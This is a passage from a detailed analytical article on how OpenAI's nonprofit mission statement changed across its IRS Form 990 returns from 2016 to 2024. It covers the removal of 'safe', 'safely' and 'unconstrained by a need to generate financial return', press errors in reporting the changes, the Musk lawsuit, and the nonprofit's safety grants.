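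As alternatives, Ebrahim cited two conversions that left a nonprofit in charge. When the California health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a health foundation. The newspaper *The Philadelphia Inquirer* became a public benefit corporation in 2016 and belongs to a nonprofit institute. Neither closely matches OpenAI, which was raising money on a different scale, including $41 billion from the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank soon after the restructuring. A nonprofit that insisted on keeping 80% might have found fewer investors. Still, regulators demanded more of Health Net than California and Delaware did of OpenAI.

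Ebrahim concluded that OpenAI's board has apparently abandoned its mission of safety, that the attorneys general have let it happen, and that the public bears the burden of both failures. He was unsure whether California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, knew about the missing word when he predicted that "safety will be prioritized". Bonta could not have seen the omission in a signed return, because Altman had not yet signed the one for 2024. But the shorter wording was already public in Taylor's announcement of the restructuring.

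### Fortune's account

On 23 February, ten days after Willison's post, the business magazine *Fortune* published Catherina Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, a report based largely on Ebrahim's article. Gioino (2026) added the wording for every year from 2016 to 2024 and a quotation in which OpenAI explained that it had "rephrased" its mission to serve the same goal. Her list made the full history available to a much larger audience, but several of her statements about that history are wrong.

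She wrote that the word "safely" was "found in every IRS filing previously". It was in only two of the eight earlier returns, those for 2022 and 2023, as her own list shows. Her statement would have been correct for "safe", which is in all eight. That is more damaging than what she reported, because it means OpenAI mentioned safe AI in its mission line in every return before the one for 2024.

Gioino also wrote that OpenAI had removed "all references to safety" in its latest form. That is true of the mission line, but elsewhere in the same return OpenAI referred to building AI that "safely benefits humanity" and described its Safety and Security Committee.

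The number in the headline is also wrong. OpenAI made five changes, and Gioino probably counted the first text as a sixth. The mistake is minor, but people are most likely to repeat this part of the story because it is in the headline.

A third claim is wrong about who filed the returns. Gioino described the 2024 return as the last time "the company claimed tax-exempt status", but the filer was the nonprofit, never the for-profit business. In that return, the nonprofit answered "Yes" to being a 501(c)(3) organisation and "No" to having liquidated, terminated or dissolved.

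Later evidence agrees with the return:

- Charity Navigator, in an entry that includes news alerts from March 2026, lists the organisation as a 501(c)(3) with the same taxpayer number as on the 2024 return.
- Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, described that month how the nonprofit was beginning to use its new resources, and gave the same one-sentence mission.
- The nonprofit has filed again. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), an extract from the *New York Times* report, describes a return for 2025 in which the nonprofit reported about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations.

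The 2024 return may be the last to cover a full year before the restructuring, which is perhaps what Gioino had in mind. The OpenAI Foundation was still a tax-exempt charity in 2026, so the public can expect more mission statements to compare.

Some other errors came from compressing Ebrahim's article. Gioino credited him as the person "who first noticed the change", a claim he had avoided making. She repeated his figure for lost control as fact. She also wrote that investors were now on the board. Ebrahim had mentioned board seats only as something investors might get if OpenAI became a more traditional company, and had written that the nonprofit chooses all the directors.

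### Republication and readers' comments

The Conversation's licence lets other outlets reprint its articles, and outlets quickly reprinted this one. telecomlive's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* carried it in India with a dateline of 15 February. Claims Journal (2026), an insurance trade publication, ran it two days later. Both copies begin with the same sentences and add no checking of their own. Most of the coverage therefore repeats two people's reading of the returns without independently confirming it.

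On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, readers of Ebrahim's article also had access to Willison's history. One reader thanked the person who had extracted it and pointed out that "safely" was added only in 2022. If the reader commented on the day Willison posted, this was ten days before Gioino's article, so the correction to her mistake was probably already public.

Another reader called the discussion's title "extremely misleading", arguing that OpenAI had rewritten the whole statement and that "safely" just happened to be one of the 50 words removed. The evidence fits a decision to replace the whole paragraph with OpenAI's standard sentence, whereas a headline about deleting one word suggests that someone singled out "safely" for removal. But that doesn't make the loss accidental, because whoever chose the replacement could see that it didn't mention safety and could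 have added a reference to it.

Other readers thought the edit mattered less than OpenAI's other actions. One pointed out that OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks in the April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Another welcomed the shorter statement because OpenAI would no longer "have to pretend", and compared it with Google's old motto, "don't be evil". This reader thought people had resented Google more for claiming to be better than other companies than for being worse. A third suspected that "safely" had only ever meant protecting the brand from embarrassing chatbot answers. None of these readers offered evidence about who edited the mission line or why, and much of the thread was about other subjects, including the etymology of "robot".

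## "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"

Willison's running joke about the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" works only if the phrase had stopped being true well before OpenAI deleted it. Whether it had depends on what the phrase means and which part of OpenAI it describes.

### What the words cover

A financial return is what investors get back on their money, which is different from revenue. A museum that sells tickets has revenue but no investors expecting a profit. The word "need" matters because an organisation can make a profit without needing one. The phrase describes OpenAI's situation and is not a promise that OpenAI would never seek a return or take money from people who wanted one.

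A reader could take the phrase in at least three ways:

- OpenAI can survive without earning money, because donations or savings cover its costs.
- OpenAI does not seek profit.
- No investor has a claim on OpenAI that shapes its decisions.

The wording best fits the claim about investors, since "return" is an investor's word and "unconstrained" refers to freedom to decide. It fits the claim about not seeking profit worst, although many people probably understand the phrase that way when a charity uses it.

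The phrase's role also changed. Through the 2020 return, it followed a goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity", and explained how OpenAI could choose the most beneficial course over the most profitable one. From 2021, it followed a mission to "build" general-purpose AI, so the phrase described whoever was building it.

### What OpenAI told the IRS in 2016

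OpenAI used the phrase in its application to the IRS for tax exemption, before it had filed any return. The Associated Press got the application from OpenAI and published highlights on ABC News in October 2024, in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

The application included several details that are not in the mission line. OpenAI told the IRS that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organisations and did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". It intended to make its research freely available and to release software under open-source licences. Its research aims included a program that could solve many different games, a robot that did housework, and technology that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language.

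These statements are better evidence that OpenAI did not seek profit than anything in its returns, but they are only plans. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer at Venable and member of the American Bar Association's nonprofit committee, told the AP that the application looked typical. He said an organisation has to report changes to its plans on its annual returns, and OpenAI had done so.

The application also shows that OpenAI had financial obligations from the start. Its assets included $10 million borrowed from Altman, which it was expected to repay. But a lender to a charity does not buy a share of its profits, so the loan does not make the phrase untrue.

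OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the AP that the organisation's missions and goals had stayed constant, though how it carried out the mission had evolved. She said OpenAI believed that developing products was the best way to accomplish the mission, and that commercial partnerships had helped. This is a reasonable defence of the aim of benefiting humanity, but a weaker one of the financial-return phrase, which described how OpenAI would carry out its mission. A few weeks later, Altman signed the 2023 return, which still contained the phrase.

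### The nonprofit's own money

ProPublica lists the nonprofit's finances for all nine years. Donations exceed total revenue for 2019 because OpenAI also reported a loss of $2.6 million under "other revenue".

| Tax year | Revenue | Donations | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,807,074 | $13,784,637 | $11,237,676 | $2,569,398 |
| 2017 | $33,228,665 | $33,228,555 | $28,668,228 | $7,129,835 |
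| 2018 | $49,968,631 | $49,917,797 | $51,549,009 | $2,172,385 |
| 2019 | $31,932,729 | $33,580,000 | $3,332,917 | $30,772,197 |
| 2020 | $3,481,784 | $2,661,461 | $12,990,543 | $21,263,438 |
| 2021 | $11,728 | $3,066 | $1,389,564 | $19,885,602 |
| 2022 | $44,485 | $1,611 | $1,294,149 | $18,635,938 |
| 2023 | $5,363,248 | $5,023,159 | $2,866,846 | $21,132,340 |
| 2024 | $691,271 | $4,433 | $7,775,308 | $14,048,303 |

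From 2016 to 2018 the phrase was true on every reading. Donations made up at least 99.8% of revenue each year, the nonprofit did the research itself, and it had no investors. It reported no income from selling services then or in any later year. The most it earned from any source other than donations was $1 million in rent, in 2019.

OpenAI still faced financial pressure in its decisions. In 2018 the nonprofit had 113 employees and spent more than it received. Its net assets at year-end would have covered about 15 days of spending at that year's rate. It depended on a few rich donors. One of them, Musk, fought with Altman and Greg Brockman in 2017 over control of OpenAI and how to raise the capital it needed, according to Fortune (2025). A donor can constrain a charity as much as an investor can. The phrase was accurate because it covers only pressure from investors, but it made OpenAI sound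 freer than it was.

By 2021 the nonprofit no longer had much need to earn money. It had six employees and revenue of $11,728, but its savings would have lasted about 15 years at the rate it spent in 2022. The claim that it could survive without earning money was therefore more secure in the years when it did very little than when it was running a research laboratory.

### After the business moved to subsidiaries

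OpenAI created the capped-profit subsidiary because donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted. As Fortune explained, Microsoft and other backers would not give billions of dollars as charity, but wanted a financial return on their investment. OpenAI gave a similar reason in its 2020 Form 990, which said the new company would help it "rapidly scale investments in compute and talent". OpenAI as a whole therefore did need to generate a financial return.

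The phrase stayed in the returns anyway. Clark signed OpenAI's 2019 return on 16 November 2020, twenty months after the subsidiary's creation, and four later returns also included the phrase. It could look true partly because a filer reports its own revenue but not that of taxable companies it controls, even if it claims credit for their work. In the 2023 return, OpenAI listed GPT-4 and the free version of ChatGPT among the milestones it had achieved through those companies, but reported no income from selling either. The accounts filed alongside the mission statement showed a small charity with two employees and no customers.

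The phrase could still be true of that charity and, at least on paper, of its board. The board controlled the business, and the subsidiaries' rules put the charitable purpose ahead of investors' profits. Investors could expect a return up to the cap, but they had no vote that could outweigh the board's.

The phrase could not describe OpenAI's subsidiaries, which were selling products and raising money from investors. After the 2021 rewrite made building AI the mission, the sentence was not wholly accurate for the nonprofit either, because the subsidiaries did that work.

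The nonprofit was less independent than it looked, because it would receive a large payment only after the business had made a great deal of money for other people. OpenAI explained in its 2024 return that, apart from its right to the profits above the caps, the nonprofit held only a small investment interest in the companies. The companies allocated it no income for 2024.

Investors could also attach conditions to their money. The clearest example is the funding round of late 2024, in which the $6.6 billion would become debt unless OpenAI changed its structure. Investors were therefore influencing one of the largest decisions OpenAI could make. The AP reported the resulting $157 billion valuation in October 2024. When Altman signed the 2023 return that November, the claim about investors was probably true only formally, in that the board could have refused.

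### What OpenAI gave up by deleting it

One argument that the deletion ended a commitment is that the phrase had lasted so long. It remained in the mission statement through four edits, including the nearly complete rewrite for 2021, and through the creation of the subsidiary, Microsoft's investments and the replacement of almost the entire board. It was then missing from a return that Altman signed 20 days after the nonprofit took its new name in the recapitalization.

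That restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit had been entitled to everything above the caps, and it now holds an ordinary 26% stake. Except on safety and security, the directors of the business can now weigh shareholders' interests against the public purpose instead of having to put the purpose first. "Unconstrained" would be hard to defend as a description of their decisions about prices, advertising or which customers get access to a model.

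In 2024 the nonprofit spent $7.1 million more than it received, a pace at which its remaining $14.0 million would have lasted about two years. A year later it reported shares and warrants worth about $167 billion. It is in no danger of running out of money, but the size of its future grants now depends heavily on the value of the business. So even the claim that the charity does not need a financial return became weaker at about the time OpenAI dropped the phrase.

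There are good objections to treating the deletion itself as the broken commitment. The phrase had been a poor description of OpenAI since 2019, so anyone who relied on it to keep investors out had been wrong for six years. Deleting it made the Form 990 more accurate. The phrase only described OpenAI's situation, so deleting it did not release OpenAI from any duty. The duties that matter are in the subsidiaries' governing documents and in the agreements with the attorneys general.

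The same 2024 return also contains a statement that looks like a stronger version of the lost phrase. In Schedule O, OpenAI listed steps it had taken to protect its tax exemption:

- It had kept control of the for-profit subsidiaries, so that they would further its exempt purposes.
- It had required their governing documents "to give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits for the other participants".
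- It had set up the structure so that the subsidiaries' activities would not flow through to the nonprofit.
- It had required contracts with the nonprofit to be on terms at arm's length or better for the nonprofit.

The requirement on governing documents is more useful than the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" because directors can use it to decide what to do when charity and profit conflict. It is also narrower, since it only gives the charitable purpose priority, so investors can still earn a great deal.

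Schedule O is weak evidence that the commitment continued, though. The same passage is in the 2023 return, which also included the phrase, so OpenAI did not write the passage to replace it. OpenAI wrote it in response to a tax question about whether a charity that takes part in a joint venture with a taxable business follows a written policy to protect its exemption. For 2024 OpenAI answered "Yes" both to having taken part in such a venture and to following a written policy, but explained in Schedule O that it "does not have a written joint venture policy". The two answers about the policy are hard to reconcile. OpenAI had also told the IRS in 2016 that it did not plan to take part in such a venture.

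The passage also describes OpenAI's structure in 2024, which the company had replaced by the time Altman signed. The priority rule limited investors' claims while the phrase was in the returns, but the passage is not evidence that the same limit applies now.

Between 2019 and 2025, the phrase was defensible for OpenAI as a whole only in the sense that the nonprofit's board could put the mission ahead of investors' returns. On balance, the deletion does coincide with a loss, because the recapitalization weakened the board's ability to do that. It would have done so whatever OpenAI wrote on its tax return.

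### The phrase and *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's lawsuit came closest to putting these questions before a court. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming among other things that they had breached a charitable trust, which is a duty to use a gift for the charitable purpose the donor intended.

The phrase could have helped show what OpenAI's purpose was. *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* (Reuters, 2026) notes that the word "charity" does not appear in the 2015 post announcing OpenAI. But the post does call OpenAI a nonprofit and includes the financial-return phrase.

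The returns would have been weaker evidence of why Musk gave, since he could hardly have donated because of a sentence in a return that OpenAI had not yet filed. Clark signed the first return on 11 December 2017, and Musk's direct donations stopped that year, according to OpenAI's timeline as reported by the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring, she wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she denied OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial, in an order published by FindLaw (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she found the evidence unclear and left the dispute for a jury.

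At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, 2026). *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, CNN, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers also argued that its mission had not changed. Six months earlier, Altman had signed a return with a much shorter mission line. The claim that the mission had not changed is defensible if the mission is only to benefit humanity, but much harder to defend if it included freedom from investors.

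Law professors Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard defended the for-profit entity in their testimony. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), there was also testimony that the entity had generated about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. That is a good answer to the accusation that OpenAI's leaders had stolen from a charity, but it does not address whether investors influence what the charity's business does.

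On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years for the charitable-trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint that OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, so the verdict does not settle what the phrase meant or whether OpenAI had broken it. It is unclear whether either side quoted the phrase or the Form 990 returns to the jury.

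The returns bear on when Musk should have known, which was the question the jury decided. The phrase appeared in the mission line every year until late 2025, but the accounts in the 2019 return showed expenses falling from $51.5 million to $3.3 million in a year, a strong sign that the research had moved elsewhere. Clark signed that return in November 2020, and OpenAI argued that Musk could not claim for any harm before August 2021.

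Musk argued that the breach was complete, or known to him, only in 2023, when he said a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI stated in its 2024 return that its subsidiaries still had "a capped profit structure". This is OpenAI's own account, but Altman signed it under penalties of perjury, and it contradicts Musk's claim that the caps were removed, on which his timing depended.

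Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. If that court revived the charitable-trust claim, a judge or jury would have to decide on what terms OpenAI accepted his money, and the phrase in its 2015 announcement would be relevant evidence.

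## "Safe" and "safely"

When OpenAI dropped the financial-return phrase from its mission statement after the 2023 return, it also dropped the words "safe" and "safely". Most commentators have discussed "safely", which appeared only in the 2022 and 2023 returns, in the phrase "safely benefits humanity". "Safe" appeared in every return from 2016 to 2023, in the phrase "safe AI technology". It has a different meaning and has received less attention, but the case against OpenAI depends more on it.

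### What each word committed OpenAI to

In OpenAI's stated goal to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology", "safe" described the products OpenAI was committing to build. Outsiders can partly check whether a model is safe, for instance by testing whether it gives instructions for making weapons. OpenAI never specified in the mission line how safe a model had to be, so the commitment was vague, but it applied to each model separately.

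"Safely" described how humanity would benefit, so it covered more than the product itself. People can benefit from a technology that also causes serious harm or puts them at serious risk. For example, if a company releases a system with a nine in ten chance of curing most diseases and a one in ten chance of causing a disaster, and the system cures the diseases, humanity has benefited but not safely.

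Either condition can hold without the other:

- A translation model might pass every safety test and still help fraudsters write convincing messages in languages they don't speak. The technology is safe by most standards, but the benefit comes with harm to the victims.
- A laboratory might keep a model that could help design dangerous viruses on isolated computers, and let a few vetted chemists use it to look for antibiotics. The model is not safe, but patients could benefit from it safely.

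In its accomplishments narrative for 2022, OpenAI described both making a product safer and protecting people from what others do with its tools. It reported that its image generator, DALL·E 2, included a technique that "improves safety", and that it monitored its tools for misuse after release.

"Safely" was in the mission sentence itself, while "safe" was in the next sentence, about OpenAI's goal, so until 2021 a reader could treat safety as a means OpenAI had chosen to achieve its mission. The commitment behind "safe" also grew in the 2021 return, when, as Willison pointed out, OpenAI undertook to build the technology itself. The mission line's safety commitment was therefore strongest in the two returns just before OpenAI removed it entirely.

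OpenAI removed "safe" and "responsibly" along with "safely", so the edit can't be defended as removing a repetition. If OpenAI had deleted only "safely", the text would have gone back almost exactly to the 2021 wording, and an editor could have defended the change that way, since people will usually benefit safely from safe technology that a company deploys responsibly.

Deleting both words changed what OpenAI tells the public more than deleting only "safely" would have. But it is weaker evidence of a motive, because whoever replaced the whole paragraph may not have thought about any particular word in it.

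### The argument from the deleted words

Ebrahim concluded from the edit that OpenAI now puts its profits ahead of the safety of its products, and Gioino passed his conclusion on to *Fortune*'s readers. Neither set out the steps. The part about safety needs something like this:

1. The mission line contained "safe" and "safely".
2. OpenAI removed them on purpose.
3. A mission line expresses an organisation's priorities.
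4. So safety now ranks lower among OpenAI's priorities than it did.

The returns themselves establish that the words were there, although only "safe" had been there from the beginning.

### Did OpenAI remove the words on purpose?

Someone decided to replace the paragraph, but it is much less clear that anyone decided to stop mentioning safety. The edit also removed the statement that AI could have "a profound, positive impact on the world", which nobody at OpenAI had a reason to hide. OpenAI (2024) had already used nearly the same short sentence in a post about its corporate structure on 27 December 2024, six weeks after Altman signed the return that contained both safety words.

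Another edit in the 2024 return is harder to reconcile with a plan to remove mentions of safety. In its 2023 narrative, OpenAI wrote that it had supported charities focused on "technology, economic impact and justice". For 2024, it changed the list to "AI research, safety, and economic impact". The list is on the same page as the mission line that lost its safety words, a few lines below it.

Someone probably updated that paragraph shortly before Altman signed. It mentions "OpenAI Foundation Scholars", a programme that OpenAI had called "OpenAI Scholars" in earlier returns, and the nonprofit had changed its name less than three weeks before he signed. Whoever updated the paragraph left in the phrase "safely benefits humanity".

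The best evidence on the other side is that every director received the return before OpenAI filed it, including Zico Kolter, whom OpenAI named in the return as chair of its Safety and Security Committee. The directors could have restored the words but did not, although a director who only skimmed the return may not have noticed that they were missing.

This evidence suggests that OpenAI chose the new sentence deliberately, whether or not it noticed that the change removed the safety words. That isn't enough to support the argument, because a company can be careless about the wording of a tax form and still take care with its products.

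### Does a mission line express priorities?

To some extent, one would expect an organisation to mention what it cares about most in its Form 990. The IRS asks for the mission that the board has adopted, and Ebrahim noted that charities have come to use these public forms to signal their missions.

But the IRS asks for a brief description of the mission, not a ranking of priorities. A hospital that describes its mission as healing the sick isn't giving clean instruments a low priority. OpenAI has defended its short sentence similarly. *How we think about safety and alignment* starts from the same mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, defines safety as "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", and concludes that safety is "thus core to our mission". On this view the word "safely" is unnecessary, because AI that does great harm does not benefit humanity.

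This defence works well against the claim that OpenAI's mission now ignores safety, but less well against the claim that something has been lost, because "benefit" allows trade-offs that "safely" does not. Someone who cares only about expected benefit could decide to release a system that would probably do enormous good but might do enormous harm, while someone who must also benefit people safely would have a separate reason to wait. "All of humanity" restores part of this protection if it means every person, since people killed by the technology have not benefited from it, but not if it means humanity in general, as most readers would probably take it.

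Earlier returns can also help test whether mission lines follow priorities. If they do, one might expect more attention to safety in 2022, when OpenAI added "safely" to the mission line in its return. The nonprofit made two grants that year, $333,333 to Duke University for "Research Support" and $30,000 to NYX Arts, a San Francisco company, for "Community Engagement on AI Impact". It labelled neither as safety work. For 2023, when both words were still in the mission line, the partners it named were Duke, a journalism institute at New York University, the American Journalism Project and Operation HOPE, a charity that works on economic opportunity. This is a limited test, because most of OpenAI's safety work took place in its subsidiaries. But nobody has argued that safety became a higher priority when OpenAI added "safely", and it would be inconsistent to treat only the deletion as evidence.

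Deleting a mention of safety could be more informative than adding one. Companies like to mention safety because doing so is easy, but removing it invites bad publicity, so a company must have a reason to remove it. This argument assumes that OpenAI expected someone to notice. Most of the earlier edits had attracted no known coverage in the years before Altman signed, so whoever approved the new sentence may not have expected any trouble.

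### A safety phrase that OpenAI dropped a year earlier

OpenAI's accomplishments narratives contain a better example for critics than "safely". For 2022, OpenAI wrote that its related organisations were legally bound to pursue its mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit" in research and deployment, "unencumbered by profit incentives". For 2023, it kept the statement that they were legally bound to pursue the mission but deleted the explanation of what that involved.

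"Uncompromised" is stronger than "safe" or "safely" because it rules out giving up some safety in return for something else. The definition of safety as mitigating negative impacts permits that trade-off. OpenAI also used "uncompromised" when describing a legal duty of the companies that build and sell its models, not in a general statement of hopes.

The two edits together make a more serious case than the 2024 edit alone. In its 2022 return, OpenAI included safety when describing the mission that bound its subsidiaries, in both the mission line and the narrative. In the 2023 return, it did so only in the mission line. In the 2024 return, it still wrote that each related organisation was legally bound to pursue the mission, but it mentioned safety in neither the mission line nor that sentence.

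In the earlier edit, OpenAI removed its firmest safety language from the 2023 return but left the mission line unchanged, so the mission line was not a reliable guide even to the rest of that return.

Neither edit changed what the subsidiaries were legally required to do, because that depends on their governing documents. For 2024, OpenAI reported only one change to the nonprofit's own governing documents, which was its new name. If it had reported removing safety from its legal purposes, the argument based on the deletion would be far stronger.

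### Does safety now rank lower?

Even if OpenAI had removed the words deliberately and mission lines did express priorities, it would not follow that profit now comes before safety. The new sentence mentions neither, only AGI benefiting humanity, so at most it shows that OpenAI puts this benefit first. Ebrahim's argument also depended on the loss of the financial-return phrase, but that phrase had described OpenAI's freedom from investors, not the relative importance of profit and safety.

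OpenAI also still named safety as an aim when it changed the sentence. In his announcement of the restructuring, published 20 days before Altman signed the return, Taylor included "building safe and aligned systems" among the joint aims of the foundation and the company. In *Our principles*, OpenAI writes that "we also need to make safe systems" and that it expects periods when it will have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further with its work. This is more specific than anything the mission line ever contained, since OpenAI at least envisages stopping.

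These statements of intention come from the organisation under suspicion, so they can't prove that safety remained as high a priority. They do show that the deletion was not part of a general retreat from talking about safety. The deletion supports only the narrower conclusion that OpenAI no longer includes safety when it describes its mission to the IRS. That still supports Ebrahim's worry about holding the directors accountable.

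### The safety language left in the 2024 return

A reader who continued past the mission line would soon have found safety again. In the accomplishments narrative for 2024, OpenAI listed five milestones that it had reached through the for-profit companies, and four of them involved safety:

- It let outside experts on misinformation, hateful content and bias test its video model, Sora, as a step "towards safe deployment".
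- It formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, "recognizing the importance of building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity".
- It announced a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to study how scientists can use AI safely in laboratories.
- It introduced "deliberative alignment", a way of training models on the text of safety rules so that they can reason about them. It also published two papers on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

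The remaining milestone was free access to the o1-mini model. OpenAI ended the paragraph by describing all this as progress towards "safe, effective, and productive" general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity.

The passage on the committee is the most important because the committee did not exist before 2024, so OpenAI had to write the passage for this return. It explained why it formed the committee in nearly the same words as its old mission line, so whoever drafted the passage still thought of the mission as including "safely". The closing phrase is weaker evidence, since OpenAI had used almost the same sentence in the two previous returns and may have just copied it.

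According to OpenAI, the committee spent 90 days developing recommendations in five areas: independent governance, security, transparency, collaboration, and bringing OpenAI's safety frameworks together. The nonprofit and its related companies reportedly adopted them. A committee that reviews safety measures before a model's release can protect people in a way that the word "safely" in a mission statement can't. But OpenAI's account doesn't include any case in which the committee delayed or changed a release. OpenAI called the committee "independent", but the committee's recommendation of independent governance suggests that it wasn't fully independent at first.

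The words "safe", "safely" and "safety" occur 7 times in the narrative for 2022, 3 times in the one for 2023 and 11 times in the one for 2024, including once in the name of the committee. Word counts are a crude measure of priorities, but these would suggest that safety became more important in 2024, while the mission line suggests the opposite.

These passages don't refute the claim that safety has become a lower priority, because the narrative lists past achievements. A company can report its safety work in one year and plan to do less of it the next.

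### What the nonprofit paid for in 2024

The return also contains evidence that does not depend on how OpenAI describes itself in prose. In Schedule I, a filer lists its grants to US organisations, with the recipient, the amount and a few words on the purpose. OpenAI listed 22 grants for 2024:

| Purpose given in the return | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Research Grant | 14 | $4,927,000 | 65% |
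| AI Safety Fund | 1 | $1,000,000 | 13% |
| Research to ensure AI safety | 1 | $333,333 | 4% |
| All other purposes | 6 | $1,350,000 | 18% |
| Total | 22 | $7,610,333 | 100% |

The three safety labels account for $6,260,333, or about 82% of the money. "Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The Superalignment grants went to 13 institutions, mostly universities, and the largest were $950,000 each to Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley. The grant for the AI Safety Fund went to Meridian Prime, an organisation in Brooklyn, and the $333,333 went to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit.

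The other six grants were for purposes such as small-scale farming, AI tutoring in school districts and research on economic opportunity.

The safety grants came to almost 30% of the nonprofit's net assets at the start of the year. Its total grants were nearly three times the $2,641,712 it gave in 2023. If spending is a better guide to priorities than wording, the nonprofit put safety research far ahead of everything else it funded that year.

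The 2024 grants are good evidence about the charity in that year but poor evidence about OpenAI after the deletion, mainly because OpenAI made them when its most recent returns still contained both safety words. A better test would be the share of the nonprofit's roughly $41 million in 2025 grants that went to safety, since the wording of its return changed that year.

The $6.3 million in safety grants is also less than a thousandth of the $6.6 billion that investors put into OpenAI in late 2024. Most of what OpenAI does or fails to do for safety happens inside the companies that build the models, and their spending is not in the nonprofit's accounts. A university with a research grant also cannot stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

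The largest category has a further weakness because the return does not give the dates of payment. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, the month it formed the Safety and Security Committee, and some of the $4.9 million may have honoured promises made while the team still existed. Continuing to pay outside researchers after closing the team could mean that OpenAI still valued the work, or that it was completing a programme it had already decided not to renew.

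### Wording and conduct

OpenAI's conduct in 2025 and 2026 could be more direct evidence of how it ranks safety. Critics can point to the lawsuits and the disbanded mission alignment team that Ebrahim cited. In OpenAI's favor, its *Research and releases* lists work on detecting misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, and on isolating the environments where it trains and tests its models. The lawsuits contain allegations and OpenAI chose what to list, so neither settles the question.

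OpenAI's wording and conduct need to be judged separately because either can change without the other. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, and six months later Altman signed a return with both "safe" and "safely" in the mission line, so the line did not reflect the change. OpenAI could likewise restore "safely" in its next return without making any model safer.

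## Why the 2024 return has a single sentence

The sentence in OpenAI's 2024 return had appeared in almost the same words in its Charter, which OpenAI published in April 2018 and still has on its website. It is harder to explain why OpenAI took more than seven years to put the sentence on the tax form, and why it did so in November 2025.

### The sentence in the Charter

The sentence in the 2024 return is "OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." These 13 words appear in the same order in the Charter. The Charter's sentence differs only in adding, after "intelligence," the abbreviation AGI and a definition of the term based on outperforming people at most paid work.

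The 2024 return leaves out the definition of AGI, so readers cannot tell which of OpenAI's definitions applies. *The OpenAI Mission*, which Brockman and Sutskever posted the day they announced the capped-profit business, describes "automated systems" that outperform humans, a slightly lower bar than the Charter's "highly autonomous" ones. The company's current About page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The difference matters because a system could be smarter than most people at reasoning and still be unable to do most paid jobs.

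An undefined term is also easier to interpret broadly. In 2025, while arguing for a new structure, OpenAI described the help people get from ChatGPT, which was not AGI by the Charter's definition, as one of the most direct ways it could imagine of fulfilling its mission.

OpenAI left out everything in the Charter that follows the mission sentence. In the next sentence, OpenAI says it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself, but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others do so. Four principles follow, on distributing benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. Under long-term safety, OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt it. It also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI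 does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI could fairly reply that none of this belongs to the mission itself, because it introduced the Charter as the principles it uses "to execute on" the mission. But the Charter also used to have a formal role in the business. When it created the capped-profit company, OpenAI (2019) wrote that the company's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the Charter's aims. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, even at the expense of their own financial stake. Investors had therefore accepted the safety section as part of the Charter.

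OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the arrangement in place since October 2025, does not mention the Charter. It says the public benefit corporation must advance "its stated mission". The legal documents may still refer to the Charter. If they don't, the single sentence now defines the mission without the Charter's several paragraphs on safety and competition.

### "Safe" on OpenAI's website

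Before the Charter, OpenAI put "safe" in the mission itself, for example in a post on its technical goals (OpenAI, 2016) and on an undated mission page. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy keeps a copy of that page, which lists 60 full-time staff, compared with 52 employees in OpenAI's 2016 return. The page probably dates from around the time of Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), which describes a $30 million grant. Lapa Ninja, a web design gallery, preserves the text of a later homepage.

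| Date | Where the wording appeared | The mission | "Safe" in that wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Post on technical goals | "to build safe AI" and spread its benefits widely and evenly | Yes |
| About 2017 | Mission page | "to build safe AGI" and spread its benefits widely and evenly | Yes |
| April 2018 | Charter | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No, but in the next sentence |
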